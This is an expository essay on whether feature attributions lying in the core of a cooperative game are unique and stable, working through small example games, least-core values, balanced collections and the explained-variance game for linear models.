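# Feature attributions in the core of a cooperative game: are they unique, and are they stable across models trained on the same data?

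## What does it mean for a feature attribution to lie in the core?

A feature attribution assigns a number to each input, or feature, of a predictive model. Together the numbers divide up a quantity the model produces, which may be a single prediction, such as a bank model's score for one loan applicant, or a figure for the whole model, such as the variance of its predictions over a dataset. The size of each number should show how much the feature mattered, and a negative number means the feature lowered the quantity.

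Many attribution methods take their rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group, in this case the features, might share what they produce together. The most common rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 and which spread through machine learning with SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). An attribution lies in the core, another concept from the same theory, when every group of features receives at least as much credit as it achieves without the others. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, trace the core to Francis Edgeworth's 1881 writings on markets and propose it as an alternative to the Shapley value for explaining models.

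### From a model to a game

A game consists of a set N of n features and a function v that gives each subset of N a worth, with v(∅) = 0. Game theorists call the subsets coalitions, and a coalition is proper if it is neither empty nor all of N. The worth v(S) should measure how well the model does with only the features in S.

A trained model usually needs a value for every input, so the game's value function must define what it means for a feature to be absent. The interventional value function replaces the absent features with baseline values, or with values drawn at random from the data, regardless of the present features' values. The conditional value function averages the model's output over the values that the absent features tend to take given the present ones. *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), illustrates the difference with the input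 (3, 8, 2, 5) when only the first two features are present. With a baseline of 9, the interventional version gives the model (3, 8, 9, 9), whereas the conditional version fills the last two places only from rows of the data that also begin with 3 and 8. The two value functions agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), so one model can yield two different games.

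Papers also differ in what v measures. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) explains image classifiers and defines v(S) as the score of one class when a fixed filler covers every part of the image outside S. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) uses the variance of the model's predictions when only the features in S vary. Yan and Procaccia train a new classifier on only the features in S and use its test accuracy as v(S).

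A small example will serve throughout. Take a model with three yes-or-no inputs and the output

60x₁x₂ + 40x₁x₃ + 20x₂x₃ − 20x₁x₂x₃.

Take the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to the baseline value 0. Each feature alone is worth 0 because every term contains at least two features. The pairs are worth v(12) = 60, v(13) = 40 and v(23) = 20, and all three features together are worth the full output, v(123) = 100. An attribution is efficient if its three credits add up to 100.

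The Shapley value gives each feature its average marginal contribution, meaning the amount by which the worth rises when the feature joins, over all orders of adding the features one by one. As a formula, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. Three features have six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them and adds nothing. It adds 60 when it follows feature 2 alone and 40 when it follows feature 3 alone, and in the two orders where it comes last it adds 100 − 20 = 80. The average is 260/6, or 43.3. The same count gives 33.3 for feature 2 and 23.3 for feature 3.

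### Excess, the core and the least core

Write x(S) for the total credit that an attribution x gives to the features in S. The excess of S is v(S) − x(S), the amount by which S is under-credited. The core is the set of efficient attributions under which no coalition has a positive excess. Here are the excesses of all six proper coalitions in the example under four efficient attributions:

| Coalition | Worth | (60, 30, 10) | (10, 50, 40) | Shapley (43.3, 33.3, 23.3) | (90, 5, 5) |
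|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | −60 | −10 | −43.3 | −90 |
| {2} | 0 | −30 | −50 | −33.3 | −5 |
| {3} | 0 | −10 | −40 | −23.3 | −5 |
| {1, 2} | 60 | −30 | 0 | −16.7 | −35 |
| {1, 3} | 40 | −30 | −10 | −26.7 | −55 |
| {2, 3} | 20 | −20 | −70 | −36.7 | +10 |

Only (90, 5, 5) is outside the core, because it gives features 2 and 3 a total of 10, while the model reaches 20 with just those two. The other three attributions are in the core, but they differ so much that feature 1 ranks first under (60, 30, 10) and last under (10, 50, 40).

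Since the credits add up to 100, giving features 2 and 3 together at least 20 is the same as giving feature 1 at most 80. The constraints on the other two pairs likewise cap feature 2 at 60 and feature 3 at 40, and the constraints on single features require only that no credit be negative. Every attribution within those limits that adds up to 100 is in the core, including the equal split of 33.3 each.

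The Shapley value is in the core here, but it need not be. Suppose features 1 and 2 duplicate each other, and the output rises from 0 to 1 only when feature 3 is present along with at least one of them. Features 1 and 3 reach the full output together, so any core attribution must give feature 2 zero. By the same argument, it must give feature 1 zero. The only core attribution is therefore (0, 0, 1), while the Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) presents this game as a market with two left gloves and one right glove. It contrasts the Shapley value, which reflects what each player contributes on average, with the core, which reflects what each could insist on. The core can thus assign zero to a feature the model uses because another feature duplicates it.

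The core can also be empty. shapiq's *The Core*, a documentation page for a Python library, has an example with three co-authors who share a $500 prize. Alone each would earn nothing, while the three possible pairs would earn $500, $400 and $350. A core division would have to pay the pairs at least $1,250 in total. Each person belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payments add up to exactly twice $500, or $1,000, and no division can work. (The page itself gives a shorter reason, that the most productive pair could take $250 each by excluding the third author. That shows only that the Shapley division is outside the core.)

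For such cases, Michael Maschler, Bezalel Peleg and Shapley introduced the least core in 1979. It is the set of efficient attributions whose largest excess over proper coalitions is as small as possible, and it is never empty. That smallest maximum excess is called the least-core value, written ε*. In the prize example, ε* is about $83.3, so some pair always falls short by at least that much.

ε* is negative when some attribution gives every proper, nonempty coalition more than its value. In the three-feature example, the excess of {3} is −x₃ and the excess of {1, 2} is 60 − (100 − x₃) = x₃ − 40. These add up to −40 for every attribution, so the larger is at least −20, and it equals −20 only if x₃ = 20. The excesses of the other coalitions are then also at most −20, provided feature 1 receives between 40 and 60. So ε* = −20, and the least core is the line segment from (40, 40, 20) to (60,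 20, 20). The Shapley value's largest excess is −16.7, so it lies in the core but just outside this segment.

Papers differ on whether ε* can be negative. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, allow negative values and therefore leave the empty and full coalitions out of the constraints. Both coalitions always have an excess of 0, so including either would keep the maximum excess from falling below 0. The same three authors require ε* to be at least 0 in Nagarajan et al. Acharya and de Raaij do too, and they also forbid negative credits. Yan and Procaccia describe the core as non-empty when ε* is at most 0, but their constraints include the full coalition and so rule out negative values. Delbianco and Tohmé make a similar slip in their definition, although their theorems clearly use negative values.

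If ε* must be at least 0, the least core equals the core whenever the core is non-empty. In the three-feature example, this requirement enlarges the least core from a short segment to the whole region in which feature 1 can have any credit from 0 to 80. So "a least-core attribution" of the same game can come from sets of very different sizes in two papers.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on the core call its attributions stable, which can lead readers to expect more than the definition guarantees. "Stable" can refer to at least three properties.

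Coalitional stability is the game theorist's sense of stability. It means that no coalition is under-credited, which is the definition of the core. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) describes it as no subset of players having an incentive to deviate. The "context-stable" attribution of Nagarajan and colleagues is also stable in this sense.

Uniqueness means that only one attribution meets the requirement. The three-feature example shows how badly a core can fail at this, and whether a given model has exactly one core attribution depends on the shape of its game. An early application ran the two properties together. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) divides a classifier's training error among the features by the Shapley value, checks whether the result lies in a version of the core, and describes the features it picks out as both unique and stable.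 The uniqueness there comes entirely from the Shapley value, which always gives one answer. Membership in the core adds only that no group of features would object. (That paper dates from January 2020, so Yan and Procaccia, who believed they were the first to consider the core for explaining models, probably were not.)

Cross-model stability means that the attribution stays nearly the same when someone retrains the model or replaces it with an equally accurate one. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) studies a related kind of stability, namely whether explanations change continuously as the model changes. Delbianco and Tohmé use the word in both the core sense and the cross-model sense. Their "stability bands" are ranges of credit within the core of one fixed model, while their "bootstrap stability" is robustness to resampling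 the data. They also present the move to the core as in line with the "stability principle" of the statisticians Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier. That principle concerns whether conclusions survive reasonable changes to the data and the modelling choices, which no core inequality tests.

An attribution in the core need not be unique or stable under retraining. Suppose retraining the example model changes v(12) to 65 and nothing else. The attribution (10, 50, 40) gives features 1 and 2 a total of 60, which is now 5 too little, so it leaves the core, while (60, 30, 10) gives them 90 and stays in. The definition of the core gave no way to tell the two apart beforehand, because it involves only one model. A rule can also be unique and stable without guaranteeing core membership. Splitting v(N) equally gives a single answer for every game, and that answer changes under retraining only as much as v(N)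 does. But the split does not depend on the values of smaller coalitions, so it is in the core of the example only by coincidence.

### The case for the core

Yan and Procaccia had several reasons for proposing the core, and they apply to features with unequal force.

One reason to want an attribution in the core is fairness to groups of features. Such an attribution gives every group at least its worth, which is the value the group achieves on its own. The Shapley value doesn't guarantee this for any particular group, because it averages over coalitions.

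Another reason is economic. If a company pays people for training data or for annotating features, a coalition of suppliers who receive less than their joint worth would do better on their own. Core payments remove that incentive to withdraw as far as possible. Yan and Procaccia add that behavioural studies have found that the core predicts how people divide payments in markets, with weaker support for the Shapley value. That evidence comes from a 1988 paper on people bargaining over money, so we can infer little from it about how people read a chart of feature importances.

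Yan and Procaccia also answer the usual defence of the Shapley value, which is that it alone satisfies a short list of axioms. They pick the attribution in the least core with the smallest sum of squares, and note that it satisfies every axiom on the list except linearity, the requirement that the attribution of a sum of two games equal the sum of their attributions. People usually justify linearity by saying they want to add up scores over test examples. Yan and Procaccia reply that this is unnecessary if the game is defined on the whole test set from the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, later proved that the same rule satisfies further axioms, including monotonicity, which requires that a feature that never lowers the worth of a coalition never get negative credit.

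On three datasets with 10 to 14 features, Yan and Procaccia tested whether the least core can be approximated from a sample of coalitions. The least core did better than Shapley algorithms in comparisons that valued training examples rather than features, under tight limits on computation. The case for using the core on features therefore rests mostly on the argument about groups.

### The objection that features cannot leave

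An allocation is in the core if no group of players could do better by leaving. This matters when the players are suppliers of data, who can refuse to sell, but features have no interests and cannot leave, so it is unclear why an explanation should meet this condition. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which recasts many explanation methods as ways of summarising a game, describes the core as resting on whether players view an allocation as favourable. That is an advantage when the players are people. For example, *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) divides credit among content creators and chooses the least core because it puts their incentives first. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* treats the core as a diagnostic rather than a constraint when a single party owns all the agents, and the features of one model are an extreme case of that.

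Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that several central concepts of cooperative game theory "may be irrelevant or misleading" for interpreting models, even though the analogy between players and features looks natural at first. They do not discuss the core by name, but it is fair to infer that their argument applies to it. They see an attribution as a way to compress 2ⁿ worths into n numbers, and the property that matters to them is efficiency, because it ties those numbers to the quantity under study. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already argued, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations. Yan and Procaccia accept one part of that critique, that these games suit non-additive models poorly, and say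 that it applies to the core as much as to the Shapley value.

The objection does seem to defeat the argument from incentives, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. An excess is the difference between two numbers, and it can be positive without any player leaving the coalition. The attribution (90, 5, 5) credits features 2 and 3 with 10 of the output, although in the same game they reach 20 on their own. Delbianco and Tohmé write that such an explanation "can be contested on its own terms".

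The core inequalities can also be stated without referring to complaints. In an efficient attribution, if the features outside S receive at least their own worth, then S receives at most v(N) − v(N∖S), which is what the model loses when S is removed. So an efficient attribution is in the core exactly when the credit of every group lies between what the group achieves alone and what the model loses without it. This is a sensible requirement for a summary, provided the worths are meaningful. If the value function feeds the model inputs that could never occur, a positive excess may reflect only those inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue more generally that no allocation can repair a badly chosen value function.

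Li and colleagues take the agent-free reading further. An attribution can be treated as an additive model of the game, which predicts the worth of a coalition by adding up its members' credits. Their Lemma 3.2 shows that the least core consists of the efficient attributions that keep the predicted worth of every coalition S between v(S) − e and v(S) + B(S) + e, with e as small as possible. With v(∅) = 0, the allowance B(S) is v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S), the part of the total that neither S nor the remaining features produce alone. The attributions in the least core are therefore best additive approximations of the game in a worst-case sense. The Shapley value is also the solution of a fitting problem, weighted least squares, up to a constant added to every credit, so choosing between the two means choosing how to measure error.

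Calling this fit the "best" overstates its quality, because the allowance B(S) lets it overshoot without penalty. In the three-feature example, B is 80 for feature 1, so with e held at 0 or above, credits of 0 and 80 for that feature count as equally good. Li and colleagues suspect that the allowance hinders a faithful approximation, and they propose methods that drop both it and efficiency.

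## When does a model have exactly one core attribution?

A model has a core attribution when its full output v(N) is large enough to give every coalition of features at least its own value at once. It has exactly one only if v(N) is just large enough to do this, so a small change in v(N) can break uniqueness.

### When a core attribution exists

In the prize example, each co-author belongs to two of the three pairs, so giving every pair weight ½ counts each person exactly once. The weighted worths add up to $625, which is more than the $500 prize.

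Game theorists call a collection of coalitions balanced if each coalition in it can carry a positive weight λ(S) such that, for every feature, the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to 1. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley, in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967), independently proved that the core is non-empty exactly when

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection.

The condition is necessary because if x is in the core, then x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. Multiplying each inequality by λ(S) and adding them gives every feature's credit a total weight of 1 on the left, so the left side is x(N) = v(N), and the condition follows. Linear-programming duality shows that the condition is also sufficient. The smallest total credit that would satisfy all proper coalitions equals the largest balanced sum of their worths. If that sum is at most v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy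 them all, and any feature can take the surplus.

Only the minimal balanced collections matter, meaning those that contain no smaller balanced collection. Three features have five of them, leaving aside N on its own. Here are the five sums for three games from the previous section and for a symmetric game in which single features are worth 0, pairs 2/3 and the whole 1:

| Balanced collection | Three-feature example | Duplicate features | Prize | Symmetric game |
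|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 20 | 1 | 350 | 2/3 |
| {2}, {1, 3} | 40 | 1 | 400 | 2/3 |
| {3}, {1, 2} | 60 | 0 | 500 | 2/3 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, at weight ½ | 60 | 1 | 625 | 1 |
| v(N), the limit | 100 | 1 | 500 | 1 |

Only the prize game violates a condition. The three-feature example is well below its limit. The duplicate-feature game and the symmetric game are exactly at their limits, and they are also the only two games with a single core attribution.

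The list of conditions grows very fast with the number of features. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, counted 41 collections for four features and more than 132 million for seven, which took their program 63 hours. The list depends only on the number of features, so each list has to be generated only once. With a stored list, they checked 5,000 six-player games in about one second, compared with 25 seconds for linear programming. A general test still has to include every condition, because none is redundant.

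Games with more structure need far fewer checks. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) studies a class that includes all convex games and some games with an empty core. For this class, it is enough to check a single balanced collection, the n coalitions that each leave out one feature. The core is non-empty exactly when the losses v(N) − v(N∖{i}) from removing each feature i on its own add up to at least v(N).

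### Convex games have a core, and usually a large one

A game is convex if a feature's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Shapley studied the cores of such games in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), later published as *Cores of convex games* (1971). The core of a convex game is never empty, and we can construct a member by adding the features one by one in any order and crediting each with its marginal contribution. The credits add up to v(N). If the members of a coalition S joined in the same order without the other features, each would join a coalition no larger than before and so contribute no more than before. These contributions would add up to v(S), so the credits to S total at least v(S).

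Every order of the features thus gives a core attribution. The Shapley value is the average of these attributions over all orders, so it is also in the core, because an average of core attributions satisfies the core inequalities. According to the survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), the attributions from single orders are exactly the corners of a convex game's core, and only convex games have this property.

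The three-feature example is convex. Its six feature orders give five distinct corners, (0, 60, 40), (60, 0, 40), (80, 0, 20), (80, 20, 0) and (40, 60, 0), because two orders give the first corner. Delbianco and Tohmé give a simple sufficient condition for convexity, which is that no interaction term is negative. The example fails this condition because its model contains the term −20x₁x₂x₃, so a game can be convex even with some negative interaction.

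The corners also give the range of each feature's credit. In any game, a core attribution gives feature i at least its worth alone, v({i}), and at most what the model loses without it, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). In a convex game both limits are attainable, because feature i receives the lower one in an order where it comes first and the upper one in an order where it comes last. So its stability band, the range of its credit over the core, is

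[ v({i}), v(N) − v(N∖{i}) ].

In the three-feature example the bands are 0 to 80, 0 to 60 and 0 to 40.

If a convex game has only one core attribution, every band has zero width, and each feature contributes the same amount whether it joins first or last. Its other marginal contributions lie between those two, so all its marginal contributions are equal. The game is then additive, meaning that the worth of a coalition is the sum of its members' separate worths, with no interactions. A convex game with any interaction has infinitely many core attributions.

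Between the additive case and the fully interacting one, some credits are fixed and others are free. *Cores of convex games* shows that the core of a convex game has dimension less than the maximum, n − 1, exactly when the game decomposes into separate games on separate groups of features. The core of a decomposed game consists of every combination of core attributions of its parts, so if a convex game splits into k groups that do not split further, its core has dimension n − k. For the model 60x₁x₂ + 40x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, feature 3 must receive exactly 40, while features 1 and 2 can divide the remaining 60 in any nonnegative amounts.

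Whether a game is additive depends on the value function as well as the model. A linear model with fixed baseline values has an additive game for any single prediction, and so exactly one core attribution. Delbianco and Tohmé use the variance of the predictions as the worth. In their game, the interaction between two features of the same linear model is 2βᵢβⱼσᵢⱼ, where βᵢ and βⱼ are the coefficients and σᵢⱼ is the features' covariance, so correlated features interact even though the model has no interaction term. If no interaction is negative and at least one is positive, the core has infinitely many points, but negative interactions can make it empty.

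### One family with many core attributions, one, or none

The symmetric game is easier to follow if the worth of a pair can vary. Let single features be worth 0, pairs t and the whole 1. The model

t(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + (1 − 3t)x₁x₂x₃

has this game at the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0. The constraint on each pair caps the remaining feature at 1 − t. Three credits of at most 1 − t can add up to 1 only if t is at most 2/3.

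At t = 0.6, no feature can receive more than 0.4. The other two then receive at most 0.8 together, so each feature must also receive at least 0.2. As t rises the range narrows, shrinks to a point, and then disappears:

| Worth of a pair, t | Range of each credit in the core | Least-core value ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −1/6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −1/15 |
| 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.34 | −1/150 |
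| 2/3 | exactly 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | core empty | 1/30 |
| 0.75 | core empty | 1/12 |

The pairs determine ε*. For any efficient attribution, the excesses of the three pairs add up to 3t − 2, since each feature's credit counts in two pairs. The largest excess is therefore at least the average, t − 2/3, and the equal split reaches that bound. At t = 0.7, this gives ε* = 1/30.

The game is convex only up to t = 0.5. Above that, the formula for convex games gives too wide a range. At t = 0.6 it gives 0 to 0.4, but every core attribution gives each feature at least 0.2. The limits v({i}) and v(N) − v(N∖{i}) are still outer limits, but the constraints from other coalitions can narrow the range.

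*On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives the case t = 0.75 as an example of a superadditive game with an empty core. In a superadditive game, two separate coalitions are never worth less after they merge. The core is empty here because adding the third feature to a pair raises its worth by only 0.25, which is too little for an attribution to give every pair at least its own worth.

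### Why a unique core is fragile

The core of the symmetric game is a single point only at the value of t beyond which it is empty. The same can be proved for every game with two or more features.

If ε* is negative, the core has infinitely many points. In that case, some efficient attribution x gives every proper coalition at least |ε*| more than its worth. If we change each credit in x by at most |ε*|/n and keep the total at v(N), no coalition loses more than |ε*|, so the new attribution is still in the core. The core therefore contains a small ball around x within the set of efficient attributions.

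A one-point core must then have ε* = 0. If we raise the worth of every proper coalition by some δ > 0, however small, and leave v(N) unchanged, every proper coalition's excess grows by δ under every attribution. The least-core value is then δ, so the core is empty.

If ε* is negative and v(N) stays fixed, the core stays nonempty under any change that raises no proper coalition's worth by more than |ε*|. If v(N) may change too, the core stays nonempty as long as no worth changes by more than |ε*|/2. But if the core contains exactly one attribution, an arbitrarily small change can make it empty.

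*The relative interior of the base polyhedron and the core* (Zhao, 2001) gives two equivalent conditions for a core with this margin. The first is that the second-largest excess is negative at the prenucleolus, the attribution that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Zhao counts N as a coalition with an excess of 0, so the second-largest excess is ε* and this condition is the same as the one above. The second is that v(N) exceeds the smallest total credit that gives every proper coalition at least its value. In the three-feature example, that total is 60, from credits of (40, 20, 0), so v(N) = 100 leaves a surplus of 40. In the symmetric game, the total is 1.5t when t is at least 0.5. At t = 2/3 it equals v(N) = 1, so there is no surplus.

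Some small changes to a game leave its core unique. In the symmetric game at t = 2/3, lowering every pair's worth widens the core from a single point into a range, but raising v(12) by δ and lowering v(13) by the same amount only moves the point to (1/3, 1/3 + δ, 1/3 − δ). The core stays unique only when the changes cancel exactly, and nothing about retraining would make them do so.

The attribution also need not change much when the core becomes empty. At t = 2/3, the core contains only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). At t = 0.7, the core is empty, but the least core contains only that same point. The three credits are unchanged, although each pair is now under-credited by 1/30. We can't infer from the core's fragility how far attributions move in general, which is a question about continuity.

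A very small interaction can change whether a model has exactly one core attribution. The additive model 50x₁ + 50x₂ has the single core attribution (50, 50). Adding −0.01x₁x₂ leaves each feature worth 50 alone but makes the two worth only 99.99 together, so the core is empty. Adding +0.01x₁x₂ instead gives infinitely many core attributions, all within 0.01 of (50, 50).

A core with many points can also be fragile, because ε* can be 0 even when the core attribution is not unique. One common cause is a feature that the model ignores. Its worth alone is 0 and the other features together are worth v(N), so under any efficient attribution the excesses of these two coalitions add up to 0, which means ε* cannot be negative. Adding an ignored fourth feature to the three-feature example leaves the first three credits free to vary as much as before but raises ε* from −20 to 0. If retraining then gave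 the fourth feature a worth of 0.01 alone, while v(123) and v(N) stayed at 100, the core would be empty. Anyone who uses ε* as a safety margin should therefore drop unused features first.

### Which cores are a single point?

Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025), in *On the set of balanced games*, worked out exactly which games have a one-point core. If every balanced sum is strictly below v(N), the core has full dimension, so it is not a single point. This condition is equivalent to ε* being negative.

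If some sums equal v(N), the coalitions in the minimal balanced collections that reach it are exactly those that receive precisely their worth in every core attribution, as Laplace Mermoud and colleagues proved. The earlier algebra gives part of the reason. When the weighted worths and the weighted credits both add up to v(N), no credit x(S) can exceed v(S). Each such coalition therefore contributes an equation x(S) = v(S), and the core is a single point exactly when these equations determine all n credits. This is the case when the matrix of these equations has rank n. The matrix has one row for each of these coalitions, always including N, with ones for members and zeros for non-members. More generally, the core has dimension n minus the rank.

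In the duplicate-feature game, the collections {1}, {2, 3} and {2}, {1, 3} both reach the limit. They force x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, which leaves 1 for feature 3. In the symmetric game at t = 2/3, the three pairs give three independent equations. Having as many equations as players is not enough, because some may be redundant. Garcia-Segador and colleagues give a four-player case in which {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1}, {2, 3, 4} reach the limit. Only three of the four resulting equations are independent, because each collection adds up to the same total. The credits of players 1 and 2 are fixed, but credit can still shift between players 3 and 4.

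Since these sums must equal v(N) exactly, a game with arbitrary real numbers as worths almost never has a one-point core. When a model does have one, the cause is usually structural, such as features that don't interact or a pair of exact duplicates.

Among games exactly on the edge of having a core, though, one-point cores are typical. In *On the closest balanced game*, Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) drew the worths of proper coalitions at random between −10 and 10, with v(N) = 0. Only 9.6% of three-player games and 0.2% of four-player games had a core and were not on this edge. They then replaced each game without a core by the closest game that has one, measuring distance by squared changes in worth. Counting both the replaced games and those left unchanged because they already had a core, about 67% of three-player games, 95% of four-player games and 99.9% of five-player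 games ended up with a one-point core. The three-player share is higher among the replaced games alone. They also proved that, as n grows, nearly all minimal balanced collections contain n coalitions, which is enough to force a single point whenever the collection reaches its limit.

Those percentages are weak evidence of how often a fitted model has a core, because the worths a model gives to coalitions are not independent random numbers. The single point also comes from an altered game, in which some coalitions are worth less than they are under the model.

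The core can also be unique in a game with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) proved that the core of such a game is a single outcome, equal to the value, if the game is superadditive and homogeneous of degree 1, so that scaling a coalition scales its worth in proportion. This result does not carry over to an image with thousands of pixels, because the game is still finite and a classifier's score rarely doubles when twice as much of the image is visible.

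### The least core always exists but can have many points

The ε-core is the set of efficient attributions for which every proper coalition has an excess of at most ε. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes the least core as the intersection of all non-empty ε-cores. Every efficient attribution is in the ε-core if ε is large enough, and each ε-core contains those for smaller ε. These sets are closed, and they are bounded because the total credit is fixed and no feature i can receive less than v({i}) − ε. Nested non-empty sets that are closed and bounded always have a point in common, so the least core is never empty.

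The balanced collections also give its value. If no excess is larger than ε, then v(S) ≤ x(S) + ε for every proper coalition. Weighting and adding these inequalities as before gives a lower bound on ε for each balanced collection, and by duality the highest bound is attainable:

ε* = max [ Σ λ(S) v(S) − v(N) ] / Σ λ(S),

where the maximum runs over the minimal balanced collections other than N alone. For the prize, the three pairs give (625 − 500)/1.5, or about $83.3. For the three-feature example, the highest bound comes from {3} and {1, 2}, and it is (60 − 100)/2 = −20.

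The same rank test applies to the least core. Lowering every proper coalition's worth by ε* (or raising it, if ε* is negative) gives a game that exactly reaches its limit and whose core is the original game's least core. In the three-feature example, {3} and {1, 2} give only two independent equations for three credits, so the least core is a line segment.

Kera and colleagues give a six-feature example in which the attributions can vary much more. Four useful features are worth 100 together, including a bonus of 60 that disappears if either of two harmful features is present. The two harmful features are worth 10 together, and all six features are worth 50. The group of four and the group of two form the binding collection, with ε* = (100 + 10 − 50)/2 = 30. Every least-core attribution must therefore give the useful features a total of 70 and the harmful features a total of −20. Only these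 two totals are fixed exactly, so the least core has four dimensions. One least-core attribution gives the harmful features +5 and −25, another gives them −10 each, and both have the same largest excess.

A least core can also be a single point, and unlike a one-point core, it can stay one under small changes in the worths. Suppose one collection of n coalitions gives a higher bound than every other collection. After a small enough change in the worths, it still does, and its n equations still determine every credit. The symmetric game at t = 0.6 is an example. Its core is a region and remains one under small changes, while its least core is the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which may move but remains a single point. This holds only if ε* may be negative; otherwise the least core at t = 0.6 is the whole core.

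## How wide is the range of core attributions for fitted models?

Delbianco and Tohmé calculated the range of core attributions for two models fitted to real data. In a linear model of phone prices, core attributions can give one feature anywhere from 30% to 63% of the total credit. For a model that forecasts retail orders, the core is empty, and every attribution gives some group of features less than the group's own value, by at least 61% of the total.

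### Dividing up the variance of the predictions

Both applications use the explained-variance game, which explains a model over a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. To find the worth of a coalition S, leave the features in S as they are in each row of the data, set every other feature to a fixed baseline such as its training average, and compute the variance of the resulting predictions. In symbols,

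v(S) = Var[ f(x_S, b_{N∖S}) ],

where f is the model and b the baseline. With no features present the prediction never changes, so v(∅) = 0. With all of them present, v(N) is the variance of the model's ordinary predictions. Delbianco and Tohmé divide every worth by v(N), so the credits are shares that add up to 1.

The game is simplest for a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. When only the features in S vary, the prediction moves with the sum of the terms βᵢxᵢ for those features. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice each covariance, so

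v(S) = Σ βᵢ²σᵢᵢ + Σ 2βᵢβⱼσᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the features in S and the second over the pairs in S. Here σᵢᵢ is the variance of feature i and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of features i and j. Each feature contributes a fixed amount and so does each pair, and nothing depends on three features at once. The interactions of a linear model are therefore exactly pairwise. An interaction is positive when the two terms tend to rise and fall together, and negative when they tend to offset each other.

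The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between its two features, so feature i receives βᵢ²σᵢᵢ + Σ βᵢβⱼσᵢⱼ, which is the covariance of its term with the prediction. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) derives the same formula for dividing the variance of a portfolio among its assets. In one of its examples, X₁ has variance 1 and X₂ = −2X₁, so the two assets have variances of 1 and 4 alone but only 1 together. The Shapley value gives them −1 and 2. The first asset gets negative credit because it hedges the second. The core of this game is empty, since no division of 1 can give the assets at least 1 and 4.

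Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use a different measure of explained variance. They define the worth of a set of features S as the variance of the best prediction of the model's output from the features in S. Adding a feature to S never lowers this worth, so no Shapley credit is negative. However, a feature can receive credit even if the model does not use it. If the model is f = x₁, and x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁ (both normal with variance 1), then x₂ receives ρ²/2. The core of that game is empty unless ρ = 0, because a core attribution would have to give at least 1 to x₁ and at least ρ² to x₂, but the total is only 1. For the same model, the game of Delbianco and Tohmé has exactly one core attribution, which gives all the credit to x₁.

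### Games with only pairwise interactions

For games like the linear model's, a short argument shows when the core exists, where its centre is and how the nucleolus relates to the Shapley value. The nucleolus (called the prenucleolus in the previous section) first minimises the largest excess, so it always lies in the least core.

Write wᵢ for the worth of feature i alone and wᵢⱼ for the interaction of features i and j, which may have either sign. Think of the features as the nodes of a graph, with a line of weight wᵢⱼ between each pair. Separating a coalition S from the remaining features cuts every line that runs between them. If c(S) is the total weight of those lines, then

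v(N) = v(S) + v(N∖S) + c(S).

The Shapley value gives each feature its own worth plus half of each of its interactions. The features in S therefore receive their own worths, all the interactions among themselves, and half of c(S), the weight of the cut between S and N∖S. Their total credit is v(S) + ½c(S), so the excess of S is −½c(S). N∖S has the same excess because it has the same cut.

Under any efficient attribution, the excesses of S and N∖S sum to v(S) + v(N∖S) − v(N) = −c(S), so the larger is at least −½c(S). Under the Shapley value, both excesses equal −½c(S) for every coalition S, so ε* is minus half the minimum cut weight. The core is non-empty exactly when every cut has non-negative weight, and it then contains the Shapley value.

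The Shapley value is also the nucleolus. To see this, take any other efficient attribution x. Among the coalitions whose excess differs between x and the Shapley value, pick one with the largest excess under the Shapley value, and call that excess a. Its complement also has excess a under the Shapley value. Under x the two excesses still add up to 2a but are no longer equal, so one of them is above a. Every coalition with an excess above a under the Shapley value has the same excess under x. So x has all the same excesses above a and at least one more, which makes its ranked list of excesses worse.

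The core and the least core are symmetric around the Shapley value φ. Reflecting an attribution x through φ gives 2φ − x. The new excess of a coalition S is −c(S) minus its old excess, which equals the old excess of N∖S. Reflection only swaps excesses between complementary coalitions, so 2φ − x is in the core, or the least core, whenever x is. Each feature's stability band is therefore centered on the feature's Shapley value.

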